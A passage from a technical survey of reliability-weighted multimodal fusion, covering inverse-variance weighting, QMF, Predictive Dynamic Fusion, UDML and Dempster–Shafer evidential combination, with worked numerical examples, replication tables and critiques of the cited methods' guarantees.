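The estimate worked for laboratory values. When they were replaced with random numbers in the severe damage test, their effective precision fell to about a fifth of its clean level, with no loss in AUROC. The X-ray variance hardly changed when the images were damaged, but neither did the AUROC, so the damage may have been too mild to matter. The ECG estimate failed, because its variance fell as noise increased, and its effective precision nearly doubled under severe noise. AUROC measures the fused prediction, so the test does not show each modality's own error, but more noise should not have increased the ECG's influence.

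A test that stopped at moderate damage would have missed this failure. At that level, the ECG's reliability weight had fallen from 0.447 to 0.357, which more than offset the shrinking variance, so the ECG's effective precision had decreased slightly. Under severe noise, the weight rose to 0.513. Developers therefore need to test each modality separately, at severities beyond those they expect in use.

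## Weighting modalities by estimated reliability

An uncertainty estimate affects a prediction only through the weights that a fusion rule computes from it. Statistics has an exact rule for one simple case, and many weighting methods for neural networks loosely adapt it.

### Inverse-variance weighting

Suppose $M$ sensors each give an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, with independent errors of variance $\sigma_m^2$. If the weights sum to 1, the weighted average has error variance $\sum_m w_m^2\sigma_m^2$. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one sensor to another makes no difference, which requires $w_m\sigma_m^2$ to be equal for all sensors. The best weights are therefore

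$$w_m = \frac{1/\sigma_m^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

and the resulting error variance is $1/\sum_j (1/\sigma_j^2)$. With variances of 0.5 and 8, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06 and the error variance is 0.47. The better sensor alone has 0.50, and equal weights give 2.13. The refitted weights in the earlier two-sensor example, 0.64 and 0.04, have the same 16-to-1 ratio. They sum to less than 1 because that predictor also used the known spread of the signal, which pulls its answers towards zero.

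The rule fails if the errors are correlated, as when rain hits two sensors at once. If the sensors' error variances are 1 and 4, the rule gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With independent errors, the combined variance is 0.8, which is better than the first sensor alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 1.12, and the best weight for the second sensor is zero.

Designers do not know a classifier's error variance, so they use an uncertainty score instead, and the formula that converts scores into weights then matters. *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026) uses weights proportional to $1/\sigma_m$ and trains $\sigma_m$ to match the loss of modality $m$'s own prediction. Losses of 0.2 and 1.8 would give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. URMF, the sarcasm detector of Wang and colleagues, uses weights proportional to $e^{1/\sigma_m^2}$, which depend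 on the overall scale of the variances as well as their ratio. Variances of 0.1 and 0.2 give weights of 0.993 and 0.007, while variances of 10 and 20 give 0.51 and 0.49. Inverse-variance weighting gives 0.67 and 0.33 in both cases.

### How QMF sets its weights

Quality-aware Multimodal Fusion (QMF), the method of Zhang and colleagues, is late fusion with weights based on the energy score. Each modality has its own classifier $f^m$, whose energy on an input serves as the uncertainty $u_m(x)$. The weight is a falling straight line in that uncertainty,

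$$w^m(x) = \alpha_m u_m(x) + \beta_m, \qquad \alpha_m < 0,$$

and the prediction is the usual weighted sum. With $\alpha_m = -0.1$ and $\beta_m = 0$, energies of −8.17 and −3.17 would give weights of 0.82 and 0.32.

Zhang and colleagues found that raw energy did not follow the loss closely enough, so they added a regulariser. The obvious target would be each example's current training loss, but a large network drives nearly all of these losses to zero. QMF instead uses $\kappa_i^m$, the average loss of example $i$ over the course of training. Networks tend to learn easy examples early and noisy ones late, so this average still separates them at the end. For two examples $i$ and $j$ in the same modality, the penalty is

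$$L_{\text{reg}} = \max\big(0,\; g\,(\kappa_i - \kappa_j) + |w_i - w_j|\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 if $w_i > w_j$, −1 if $w_i < w_j$ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose example $i$ was harder, with average losses of 0.9 and 0.2, but has the larger weight, 0.6 against 0.5. The penalty is $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$. If the weights trade places, the expression inside the maximum is $-0.7 + 0.1$ and the penalty is zero.

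QMF's training objective is the sum of the fused prediction's loss, the separate loss of each modality's classifier, and 0.1 times the regulariser. Because the separate losses also help against modality competition, comparing QMF with a late-fusion model trained without them would not isolate the effect of the modality weights.

### The error bound

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for two-class problems with the logistic loss. This loss is convex, so if an input's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the loss of the fused prediction is at most the weighted average of the separate losses:

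$$\ell(f(x), y) \le \sum_m w^m \ell^m.$$

The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus the covariance, so the right-hand side has the expectation $\sum_m \mathbb{E}[w^m]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^m] + \sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(w^m, \ell^m)$. Replacing each expected loss with a standard bound based on $N$ training examples gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{GError}(f) \le \sum_m \mathbb{E}[w^m]\big(\hat E^m + R_m\big) + \sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(w^m, \ell^m) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

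Here $\hat E^m$ is the training error of modality $m$'s classifier, and $R_m$ measures how flexible that classifier is. With static weights the covariance is zero. If dynamic weights have the same averages as the static ones and each modality's weight falls as its loss rises, the covariance is negative and the bound is lower.

Take two inputs on which the two modalities have losses of (0.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 0.2). Equal weights give an average weighted loss of 1.0. Putting 0.8 on the better modality each time gives $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1.8 = 0.52$. Each modality still has an average weight of 0.5 and an average loss of 1.0, so the whole improvement comes from the covariance. For each modality it is

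$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1.8}{2} - 0.5 \times 1.0 = -0.24,$$

and the two terms sum to −0.48. Weights that favour the wrong modality by the same amount would raise the weighted loss to 1.48.

The true loss of the fused prediction is lower than these figures. Logistic losses of 0.2 and 1.8 correspond to scores of about 1.51 and −1.62, where a positive score means a correct answer. Equal weights give a fused score of −0.06, which is narrowly wrong, and a loss of 0.72. The dynamic weights give a score of 0.88 and a loss of 0.35.

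### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem compares two upper bounds on error, and a smaller upper bound does not ensure a smaller error. In the next example, equal weights get both inputs right and dynamic weights get one wrong, even though the dynamic weights meet both of the theorem's conditions.

| | Scores of modalities 1 and 2 | Dynamic weights | Fused score, equal weights | Fused score, dynamic weights |
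| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 9, −2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Input 2 | 1, −0.8 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.26 |

The average weighted loss falls from 0.90 to 0.78, as the theorem requires, but the average true loss rises from 0.34 to 0.42. The covariance compares each modality only with itself across inputs. Modality 2 does better than usual on input 2, so its weight goes up, even though modality 1 still does better on that input. Fusion depends on how the modalities compare on the same input, which neither condition of the theorem covers.

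The convexity step also needs weights that sum to 1 for every input, and QMF's straight-line rule does not ensure this by itself.

For distribution shift, the theorem's most serious limit is that it assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution. It concerns how well a model generalises from a finite sample, but a new kind of sensor damage can change both the losses and the covariance. In Palo and colleagues' test, the electrocardiogram encoder had nearly twice its normal influence under severe noise. The covariance for such an encoder could be negative on clean data and positive after the shift.

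Finally, the theorem's usefulness depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, which must rise with the loss. Zhang and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that QMF achieved only a mild correlation on its two indoor-scene datasets.

### QMF's results in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested QMF on two datasets of colour and depth images (NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D) and two of images with text (FOOD101 and MVSA). They corrupted half of the modalities, adding Gaussian noise to images and blanking out text, and averaged the results over three to ten training runs. The table shows accuracy on clean data and at noise level 10, the heaviest in the main comparison.

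| Dataset | Best single modality | Concatenation | Late fusion | QMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYU Depth V2 | 63.30%, 45.46% | 70.30%, 53.20% | 69.14%, 51.99% | 70.09%, 55.60% |
| SUN RGB-D | 56.78%, 42.94% | 61.90%, 45.64% | 62.09%, 47.33% | 62.09%, 48.58% |
| FOOD101 | 86.46%, 43.88% | 88.20%, 49.86% | 90.69%, 58.00% | 92.92%, 62.21% |
| MVSA | 75.61%, 47.41% | 65.59%, 46.12% | 76.88%, 55.16% | 78.07%, 61.28% |

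QMF beat every baseline in the table under heavy noise, and it never did worse than the best single modality. Its advantage over late fusion was smallest on SUN RGB-D, at 1.25 points, and largest on MVSA. QMF's results also varied less between training runs. On NYU Depth V2 under heavy noise, its worst run reached 51.07%, compared with 44.95% for late fusion's worst run.

Some of QMF's smaller leads are uncertain. The paper's appendix lists concatenation on SUN RGB-D at 62.48% on clean data and 48.01% under heavy noise, instead of 61.90% and 45.64%. With the appendix figures, QMF is slightly behind concatenation on clean data and only about half a point ahead under heavy noise. Two other dynamic methods beat QMF on NYU Depth V2 at the middle level of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

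Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the weights correlated with the losses of individual test examples on FOOD101. The figures are absolute correlations, so higher is better.

| Source of the weights | Clean | Noise level 5 | Noise level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 0.391 | 0.433 | 0.486 |
| Entropy | 0.397 | 0.420 | 0.452 |
| Energy | 0.272 | 0.429 | 0.510 |
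| Evidence | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.265 |
| QMF | 0.498 | 0.652 | 0.735 |

Raw energy was worse than plain entropy on clean data, so QMF's high correlations depend heavily on its training. The clean column, where the correlation was about 0.5, is the fairer test because the two noisy columns pool damaged and intact inputs, which can inflate a correlation.

An ablation on NYU Depth V2 leaves open whether the dynamic, uncertainty-based weights cause the improvement. At noise level 10, late fusion without the dynamic weights or the regulariser reached 51.94%. Adding only the weights raised this to 55.14%, adding only the regulariser raised it to 55.44%, and adding both raised it to 55.81%. The regulariser alone therefore achieved about 90% of the total gain. It acts on quantities computed from the classifiers' scores, so it can improve the classifiers even if the final sum uses fixed weights. A cleaner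 test would replace each dynamic weight in a trained QMF model with its average and change nothing else.

### Predictive Dynamic Fusion

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Dynamic Fusion*, objected that QMF considers each modality in isolation. They also noted that the first part of QMF's bound depends on the average weights, so a negative covariance alone does not guarantee a lower total. Their own bound has two kinds of covariance, which imply that a modality's weight should decrease with its own loss and increase with the other modalities' losses.

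The second condition adds less than it seems to, because if the weights sum to 1, one modality's weight can rise only when the others' fall, and the cross-modal terms follow from the original ones. The new covariance expression then equals QMF's $\sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(w^m,\ell^m)$ for any number of modalities. Cao and colleagues remove the dependence on average weights by replacing each average with its upper limit of 1, which loosens the bound. In the example with losses of 0.2 and 1.8, their bound is 1.52 and QMF's is 0.52, leaving out the terms for complexity and sample size. The counterexample in the previous table also satisfies their conditions.

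The method itself differs more. For each modality, a small network reads the encoder's features and predicts $\hat p_m$, the probability that the modality's classifier gives to the correct label. During training the label is available, so this network has a direct target. Cao and colleagues chose to predict the probability because the loss has no upper limit and usually sits close to zero, where small errors matter a lot. The weight then takes three steps:

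1. Compute a predicted loss $\hat\ell_m = -\log \hat p_m$ and add the other modalities' share of the total loss to the modality's own confidence: $b_m = \hat p_m + \sum_{j\ne m}\hat\ell_j / \sum_j \hat\ell_j$.
2. Multiply $b_m$ by a factor $k_m$, which is below 1 if the modality's class probabilities are flatter than the other's and 1 otherwise.
3. Apply the softmax function to the products, so that the weights sum to 1.

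If the predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, then $b_1 = 1.77$ and $b_2 = 0.63$. If the second modality's probabilities are also half as peaked as the first's, then $k_2 = 0.5$ and the final weights are 0.81 and 0.19.

In this formula, each $b_m$ lies between 0 and 2, so with two modalities the larger weight is at most $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. Even a completely ruined input therefore keeps at least 12% of the weight, and its raw scores may be large enough to decide the answer.

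Cao and colleagues report higher accuracy than QMF on all five of their datasets, including 63.09% against 61.28% on MVSA at noise level 10. In that test, each of the three ingredients alone scored below QMF, with results from 60.11% to 61.22%. On MVSA examples where the two modalities disagreed, which is where the weights matter most, their method was right 77.49% of the time, against 73.45% for QMF and 60.58% for late fusion. Their advantage nearly vanished when they varied the noise over time on CREMA-D, the set of acted emotion clips. Their method scored 61.40% there, against 61.20% for QMF and 60.80% for late fusion.

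They also checked whether the covariance expression was negative, using 50 models trained on NYU Depth V2 for each version of the weights. With the predicted confidence $\hat p_m$ alone and no noise, it was negative in somewhat more than half of the models. With the complete weights, the proportion rose to as much as 90%. The condition may have sometimes failed because the proof uses the true probability of the correct label, while the deployed model has only a prediction of it.

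### Reruns by other teams

Under the same kind of noise, Cao and colleagues later retrained QMF on NYU Depth V2, and *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) retrained both QMF and Predictive Dynamic Fusion on three datasets. The table gives average accuracy at noise level 10.

| Dataset and experiment | Late fusion | QMF | Predictive Dynamic Fusion |
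| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYU Depth V2, 2023 original | 51.99% | 55.60% | – |
| NYU Depth V2, 2024 rerun | 60.55% | 60.18% | 62.56% |
| NYU Depth V2, 2026 rerun | 48.65% | 49.04% | 48.61% |
| SUN RGB-D, 2023 original | 47.33% | 48.58% | – |
| SUN RGB-D, 2026 rerun | 41.27% | 46.45% | 44.92% |
| FOOD101, 2023 original | 58.00% | 62.21% | – |
| FOOD101, 2026 rerun | 59.51% | 61.86% | 62.77% |

On NYU Depth V2, QMF lost its advantage over late fusion in both reruns, and Predictive Dynamic Fusion lost its advantage in the rerun by another team. The results for late fusion alone varied by about 12 points across the three papers, several times the gain any of them reports for dynamic weights. Differences in training set-up therefore matter more on this dataset than the weighting rule. Both methods kept their advantage over late fusion on SUN RGB-D and FOOD101.

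Other dynamic methods did much worse in the 2024 rerun on NYU Depth V2. DynMM, which adapts the network to each input, reached 46.79%, and Trusted Multi-View Classification, which combines evidence from each modality, reached 50.61%, compared with 60.55% for late fusion. On PIE, a set of face images with three modalities, QMF and late fusion scored within about 1.3 points of each other at every noise level.

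Xu, Guo and colleagues' own model applies learned attention weights to features. Training pulls the ratio of two modalities' attention towards the ratio of their confidences, but less strongly when the feature vectors differ greatly in size. The full model reached 58.11% on NYU Depth V2 under heavy noise. Without the two special training losses, the same network reached 55.02%, about six points above the reruns of QMF and Predictive Dynamic Fusion, so most of the full model's lead over those methods came from the rest of the model.

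Energy-based weights may also have no effect when the task is not classification. In *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features*, Kim and Riggan (2026) estimated how positive and how intense emotions were in video clips. Their version of QMF has no learned parameters and uses the length of each feature vector as its quality score. With one of their video encoders, agreement with human ratings averaged 0.288 both with and without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding modality dropout, with the less reliable modality dropped more often, raised the average to 0.313.

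### Dual suppression and UDML

*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* presents Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Learning (UDML), a method that addresses two faults in earlier weighting schemes. The first is that their estimates are poor when noise is very low or very high. The paper's test on CREMA-D adds increasing noise to the images and tracks the weight derived from learned feature variance, the kind of estimate that Gao and colleagues use. The weight hardly changed below a noise level of 4, and the ruined images still had considerable weight above 10.

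The second fault, dual suppression, appears when a modality is both under-trained and down-weighted. On CREMA-D, the under-trained modality is the pictures. UDML measures how far the model depends on each modality by removing one modality at a time and recording how much the output scores change. Scaled to sum to 2, the dependencies were about 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for pictures. As an approximation, the real influence of a modality is its weight multiplied by its dependency. With equal weights, pictures then have only 20% of the influence. If the pictures are noisy and a dynamic rule cuts their weight to 0.25, their share drops to

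$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.4}{0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 1.6} = 7.7\%.$$

The rule was meant to produce 25%. The network already underused the pictures, so lowering their weight reduced their influence further. The paper found that this could make dynamic weights do worse than static ones in a test with noise only in the pictures.

To estimate noise, UDML adds Gaussian noise of a known level $\sigma$ to the raw input. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for the features, and a small network learns to predict $\sigma$ from the variance. The loss for this task does not alter the encoder. The square of the predicted level serves as the uncertainty $\rho_m$, and the weights satisfy

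$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{1/(\rho_1\alpha_1)}{1/(\rho_2\alpha_2)},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the dependency. This is inverse-variance weighting with a correction for dependency. In the example, the correction raises the weight of the noisy pictures from 0.25 to 0.57, which restores their influence to the intended 25%. Training spends the first half of its schedule on clean data and adds noise only in the second half.

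The table compares methods on CREMA-D with Gaussian noise in half of the modalities. LDDU is a 2025 method that also represents features as distributions.

| Method on CREMA-D | Clean | Noise level 5 | Noise level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late fusion | 58.83% | 49.49% | 47.00% |
| QMF | 66.92% | 58.03% | 54.21% |
| LDDU | 68.56% | 60.32% | 56.14% |
| UDML | 70.02% | 67.53% | 62.96% |

UDML lost 2.5 points at the middle noise level, where LDDU lost 8.2. It did about as well with salt noise, which its noise estimator was not trained on, reaching 68.32% and 64.48%. On MVSA, its lead over LDDU shrank to 1.4 points at the heaviest Gaussian noise. Adding UDML to two existing feature-level models, MMTM and mmFormer, raised their accuracy on all three datasets tested.

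In the ablation on CREMA-D at noise level 5, removing the noise estimator lowered accuracy from 67.53% to 64.60%, and removing the dependency correction lowered it to 64.10%. The paper concludes that removing the correction hurts most, but on MVSA and on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of action clips, removing the estimator lowered accuracy more. Both reduced versions still scored about four points above LDDU on CREMA-D, so something else in the training must account for part of the lead. One candidate is exposure to noise in the second half of training, which could work like corruption augmentation if the classifier also learned from the noisy inputs. The comparison includes no late-fusion model trained on the same noise.

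The dependency correction has its own weakness, which is that it treats all dependency as bias. On CREMA-D, with equally clean inputs, UDML gives pictures a weight of about 0.8 and sound 0.2, which makes their influence equal. But in Cao and colleagues' runs, sound alone was right 58.67% of the time and pictures alone 43.60%, so some extra reliance on sound is probably justified. The UDML paper also acknowledges that examples from rare classes may look uncertain because the model has seen few of them. UDML could then suppress a clean input.

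A follow-up involving one of the same researchers drops the dependency correction and returns to something closer to the original statistical rule. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, train a similar noise estimator and treat a missing modality as the extreme case of a noisy one. With half of each input masked on CREMA-D, their model reached 67.80%, compared with 62.69% for the better of two earlier methods for incomplete data. With predicted noise levels $\hat\eta_m$, their weights are proportional to

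$$\sum_{j \ne m} \hat\eta_j^2.$$

This is exactly inverse-variance weighting for two modalities, but not for three. If one modality is noiseless and the other two are equally noisy, the noiseless one gets half of the total weight no matter how noisy the others are.

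## Combining modality evidence with Dempster–Shafer rules

QMF and similar methods first compute an uncertainty score and then convert it into a weight. Evidential methods build the uncertainty into the prediction instead. Each modality's classifier divides part of its belief among the classes and leaves the rest, called vacuity, unassigned. A rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, then merges the modalities, and those with high vacuity have less influence on the result.

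### Evidence, belief and vacuity

An evidential head replaces the softmax layer at the end of a classifier. For each of $K$ classes it outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible vectors of class probabilities. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the belief in class $k$, the vacuity and the predicted probability are

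$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S} = b_k + \frac{u}{K}.$$

The beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1. Suppose the scene classifier chooses between kitchen and office, and its colour head outputs evidence of 7 for kitchen and 1 for office. Then $S = 10$, the beliefs are 0.7 and 0.1, the vacuity is 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

With two classes, evidence of 70 for each gives even odds, and so does no evidence, but the vacuity is 0.014 in the first case and 1 in the second. In principle, vacuity can therefore separate a picture that supports both answers from one that supports neither, which a softmax output cannot do.

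### The training loss

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, brought evidential heads into multimodal fusion. For a training example with correct class $y$, their loss is

$$\ell(\alpha) = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y) + \lambda_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. The digamma function $\psi$ behaves much like a logarithm for large values. For the colour head above, these terms come to 0.24 if the room is a kitchen and 1.83 if it is an office. For a head with no evidence, they come to 1 in either case, so strong evidence for the wrong class is penalised more than no evidence.

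The last term penalises the distance from a flat Dirichlet distribution. It uses $\tilde\alpha$, in which the correct class's parameter is reset to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes adds to the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.19 for a kitchen and 1.20 for an office. Its weight $\lambda_t$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, because a strong penalty at the start could teach the network to output flat distributions for every input.

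Han and colleagues apply this loss to each modality's prediction as well as to the combined one. Their method therefore includes the separate losses that counter modality competition, regardless of how it combines the evidence.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the gradients of this loss vanish where the evidence is zero, so a network cannot learn from the examples on which it most needs correction. Like the loss for a learned variance, this loss also does not constrain the output on unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence for them may be high.

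### Dempster's rule

Suppose the depth head gives beliefs of 0.1 for kitchen and 0.5 for office, with a vacuity of 0.4. Dempster's rule multiplies every part of one opinion by every part of the other.

| | Depth: kitchen 0.1 | Depth: office 0.5 | Depth: vacuity 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour: kitchen 0.7 | 0.07, kitchen | 0.35, conflict | 0.28, kitchen |
| Colour: office 0.1 | 0.01, conflict | 0.05, office | 0.04, office |
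| Colour: vacuity 0.2 | 0.02, kitchen | 0.10, office | 0.08, vacuity |

Products that pair two different classes make up the conflict $C$, here 0.36. The rule discards them and divides the rest by $1 - C$ so that the total is 1 again:

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} b_i^1 b_j^2, \qquad b_k = \frac{(b_k^1 + u^1)(b_k^2 + u^2) - u^1 u^2}{1 - C}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1 u^2}{1 - C}.$$

The superscripts on $b$ and $u$ number the modalities. The product in the formula for $b_k$ covers the table's three cells for class $k$ plus the vacuity cell, which the last term removes. The combined beliefs are $0.37/0.64 = 0.578$ for kitchen and $0.19/0.64 = 0.297$ for office, with a vacuity of $0.08/0.64 = 0.125$. A third modality would combine with this result in the same way.

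A modality with no evidence has a vacuity of 1 and leaves the other modality's opinion unchanged. But the rule treats the modalities as independent sources of evidence. The combined vacuity of 0.125 corresponds to total evidence of 14, although the two heads supplied only 8 and 3 and gave different answers.

Han and colleagues tested the method on six datasets and added noise to half of the modalities. It kept its accuracy much better than several uncertainty-based classifiers trained on concatenated features. That comparison did not include a version that averaged the predictions of evidential heads, so it does not show what Dempster's rule contributed. On most of the datasets, the modalities were different features computed from the same picture, which makes the assumption of independence harder to justify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024)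 adds that the rule assumes consistent modalities and overlooks complementary ones.

The tests by Cao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues were less favourable. In one, the method did worse than plain late fusion, and in the other, evidence was a worse indicator of each modality's loss than plain entropy.

### Why disagreement cannot raise vacuity

The combined vacuity of 0.125 is lower than either input's, even though the sensors favour different rooms. This is true in general, provided both vacuities are above zero. Every product in $C$ pairs a belief from one modality with a belief from the other, so

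$$C \le (1-u^1)(1-u^2) \le 1-u^2, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad u = \frac{u^1u^2}{1-C} \le \frac{u^1u^2}{u^2} = u^1.$$

Swapping the two modalities gives $u \le u^2$, so however strongly they conflict, the combined vacuity never exceeds the smaller input, and the combined evidence is never less than that of the more confident modality. Conflict does leave the combined vacuity higher than agreement would. It is 0.125 here, but would have been 0.091 if the depth head had favoured kitchen by the same margin.

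Suppose one sensor assigns a belief of 0.9 to kitchen, the other assigns 0.9 to office, and each has a vacuity of 0.1. The rule returns equal beliefs of 0.474 and a vacuity of 0.053, about half of what each sensor reported. The predicted probabilities are equal, so their entropy is at its maximum. A user who looked only at vacuity would conclude that the model had plenty of evidence.

This contradicts an argument in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, which prefers Dempster's rule on the grounds that its normalisation penalises conflicting evidence. Dividing by $1 - C$ enlarges the evidence that remains after the conflict is removed. The paper has to cap the factor $1/(1-C)$ at 1,000 to keep the calculation numerically stable.

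Lotfi Zadeh raised an objection in 1979 with a more extreme example. The first source has a belief of 0.99 in class 1, and the second has an equally strong belief in class 2. Both put their remaining 0.01 on class 3, which leaves no vacuity. Class 3 is the only class to which both assign belief, so the rule keeps only its product, $0.01 \times 0.01$. Rescaling then gives full belief to a class that is very unlikely according to both sources.

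An evidential head always has some vacuity, which softens this paradox. If 0.01 of each source's belief moves from its top class to vacuity, the combined beliefs become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.015. This removes the absurd answer, but the result is still overconfident because its vacuity is 0.005, half that of each source.

### Discounting sources that conflict

One remedy turns conflict into vacuity instead of discarding it. Yager's rule adds all of $C$ to the vacuity, which would raise it in the kitchen example to $0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44$. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a method for combining retrieved documents that contradict each other, uses an adjustable parameter to set how much of the conflict becomes vacuity.

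Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, weaken the conflicting sources before combining them. They measure the conflict between two modalities as

$$D_{12} = \tfrac12\sum_k |p_k^1 - p_k^2| \,\cdot\, (1-u^1)(1-u^2),$$

which is large only if the predictions differ and both modalities are confident. Each modality then gets a reliability $\eta^v = \prod_{j \ne v} (1 - D_{vj})$. The method multiplies its beliefs by $\eta^v$ and adds what they lose to its vacuity. Finally, it averages the evidence of all modalities.

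In the kitchen example, the probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), so $D_{12} = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which leaves 76% of each modality's belief. The table compares this result with those from other rules.

| Rule | Belief in kitchen | Belief in office | Vacuity | Probability of kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0.578 | 0.297 | 0.125 | 0.641 |
| Add the evidence | 0.577 | 0.269 | 0.154 | 0.654 |
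| Average the evidence | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.633 |
| Yager | 0.370 | 0.190 | 0.440 | 0.590 |
| Discount, then average | 0.341 | 0.203 | 0.456 | 0.569 |

The vacuity varies almost fourfold, but every rule answers "kitchen".

Averaging all the evidence at once also makes the result independent of the order of the modalities. An earlier method averaged two modalities at a time, which always gave the last modality half the weight. With evidence of 3, 5 and 10 for a class, that method gives 7 in that order and 5.25 in reverse.

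Bezirganyan and colleagues tested whether vacuity could detect conflict. They replaced one modality in each test example with data from a different class, then measured how well the combined vacuity separated these examples from intact ones. A score of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

| Dataset | Dempster | Averaged evidence | Discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
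| HandWritten (digits) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| PIE (faces) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Scene15 (scenes) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Discounting was much better on three datasets. On PIE, Dempster's rule scored below chance, so mismatched inputs tended to get *lower* vacuity than intact ones. Discounting hardly helped on the last two datasets because at least one modality was already very uncertain, which keeps $D$ small. The result on PIE also depended on how the heads produced evidence. The score was 0.71 with an exponential function and 0.34 with softplus, which grows more slowly.

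The choice of rule made little difference to accuracy, and Bezirganyan and colleagues report no statistically significant effect. On the mismatched examples, discounting and Dempster's rule were within about one percentage point of each other on every dataset. Pairwise averaging looks like an exception, with 90.17% accuracy on mismatched HandWritten examples against 97.58% for discounting. HandWritten has six modalities, so the unequal weights that pairwise averaging gives them matter more there.

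Discounting detects a disagreement but cannot identify which source is at fault. Suppose two of three sensors assign a belief of 0.9 to "kitchen" and a faulty third assigns 0.9 to "office", each with a vacuity of 0.1. The method keeps 27% of each working sensor's belief and 7% of the faulty sensor's. The combined answer is still "kitchen", but its probability is only 0.58 and the vacuity is 0.81. The high vacuity is useful if a person can check the case, but less useful if the machine has to act. Bezirganyan and colleagues add a parameter that reduces the discount for mild conflicts.

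A reliability learned in training avoids this loss of belief but cannot adjust to a new fault. *EsurvFusion* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2024), which predicts cancer patients' survival, learns a reliability for each modality and applies the same discount to that modality in every patient.

Discounting has an effect only when the modalities conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied it to drone detection with colour and thermal cameras. Using both cameras worked better than using either alone, but discounting performed no differently from plain averaging because the cameras almost never contradicted each other.

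### A controlled test on drone detection

Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, tested evidential heads and Dempster's rule separately. In their main experiment, the task was to decide whether a drone was present in ten-second clips of video, sound and radio signals from the TRIDENT dataset. They froze the encoders, trained the heads on clean data, and added noise to the sound and video at test time.

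Ordinary late fusion combined three standard classifiers with learned weights. The two evidential versions shared a set of heads, but one averaged the probabilities and the other applied Dempster's rule. Error ranking is the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error ranking by entropy | Error ranking by vacuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
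| Ordinary late fusion | 92.42% | 0.154 | 0.496 | – |
| Evidential heads, averaged | 97.20% | 0.254 | 0.942 | 0.880 |
| Evidential heads, Dempster–Shafer | 97.53% | 0.091 | 0.942 | 0.935 |

The test set has 1,320 quarter-second segments, but they come from only 33 clips, and errors cluster within clips. Golovchits and colleagues therefore computed error intervals by resampling whole clips. Dempster's rule beat averaging by 0.33 points, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 1.67. With a different but equally valid way of converting the heads' outputs into beliefs, averaging did better by 0.56 points, again within the error interval. The data are compatible with a small advantage for Dempster's rule, a small disadvantage or no difference.

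The gain from evidential heads with averaging over ordinary late fusion is better supported, with an interval from 0.61 to 11.06 points. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidential loss, because the two systems also combine their predictions differently. A cleaner control would retrain ordinary softmax heads on the same frozen encoders and average their probabilities.

Dempster's rule gave clearly better calibration than averaging, which made the model underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of ordinary late fusion from 0.154 to 0.057. It might also have corrected the underconfidence of the averaged evidential model, but Golovchits and colleagues did not apply it to that model.

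Vacuity ranked errors no better than entropy, which needs no evidential head. Entropy ranked errors very differently well for the evidential models and for late fusion, but even this large difference is uncertain. The errors came from only four to eight clips, and the difference was not significant when the analysis treated each clip as one unit.

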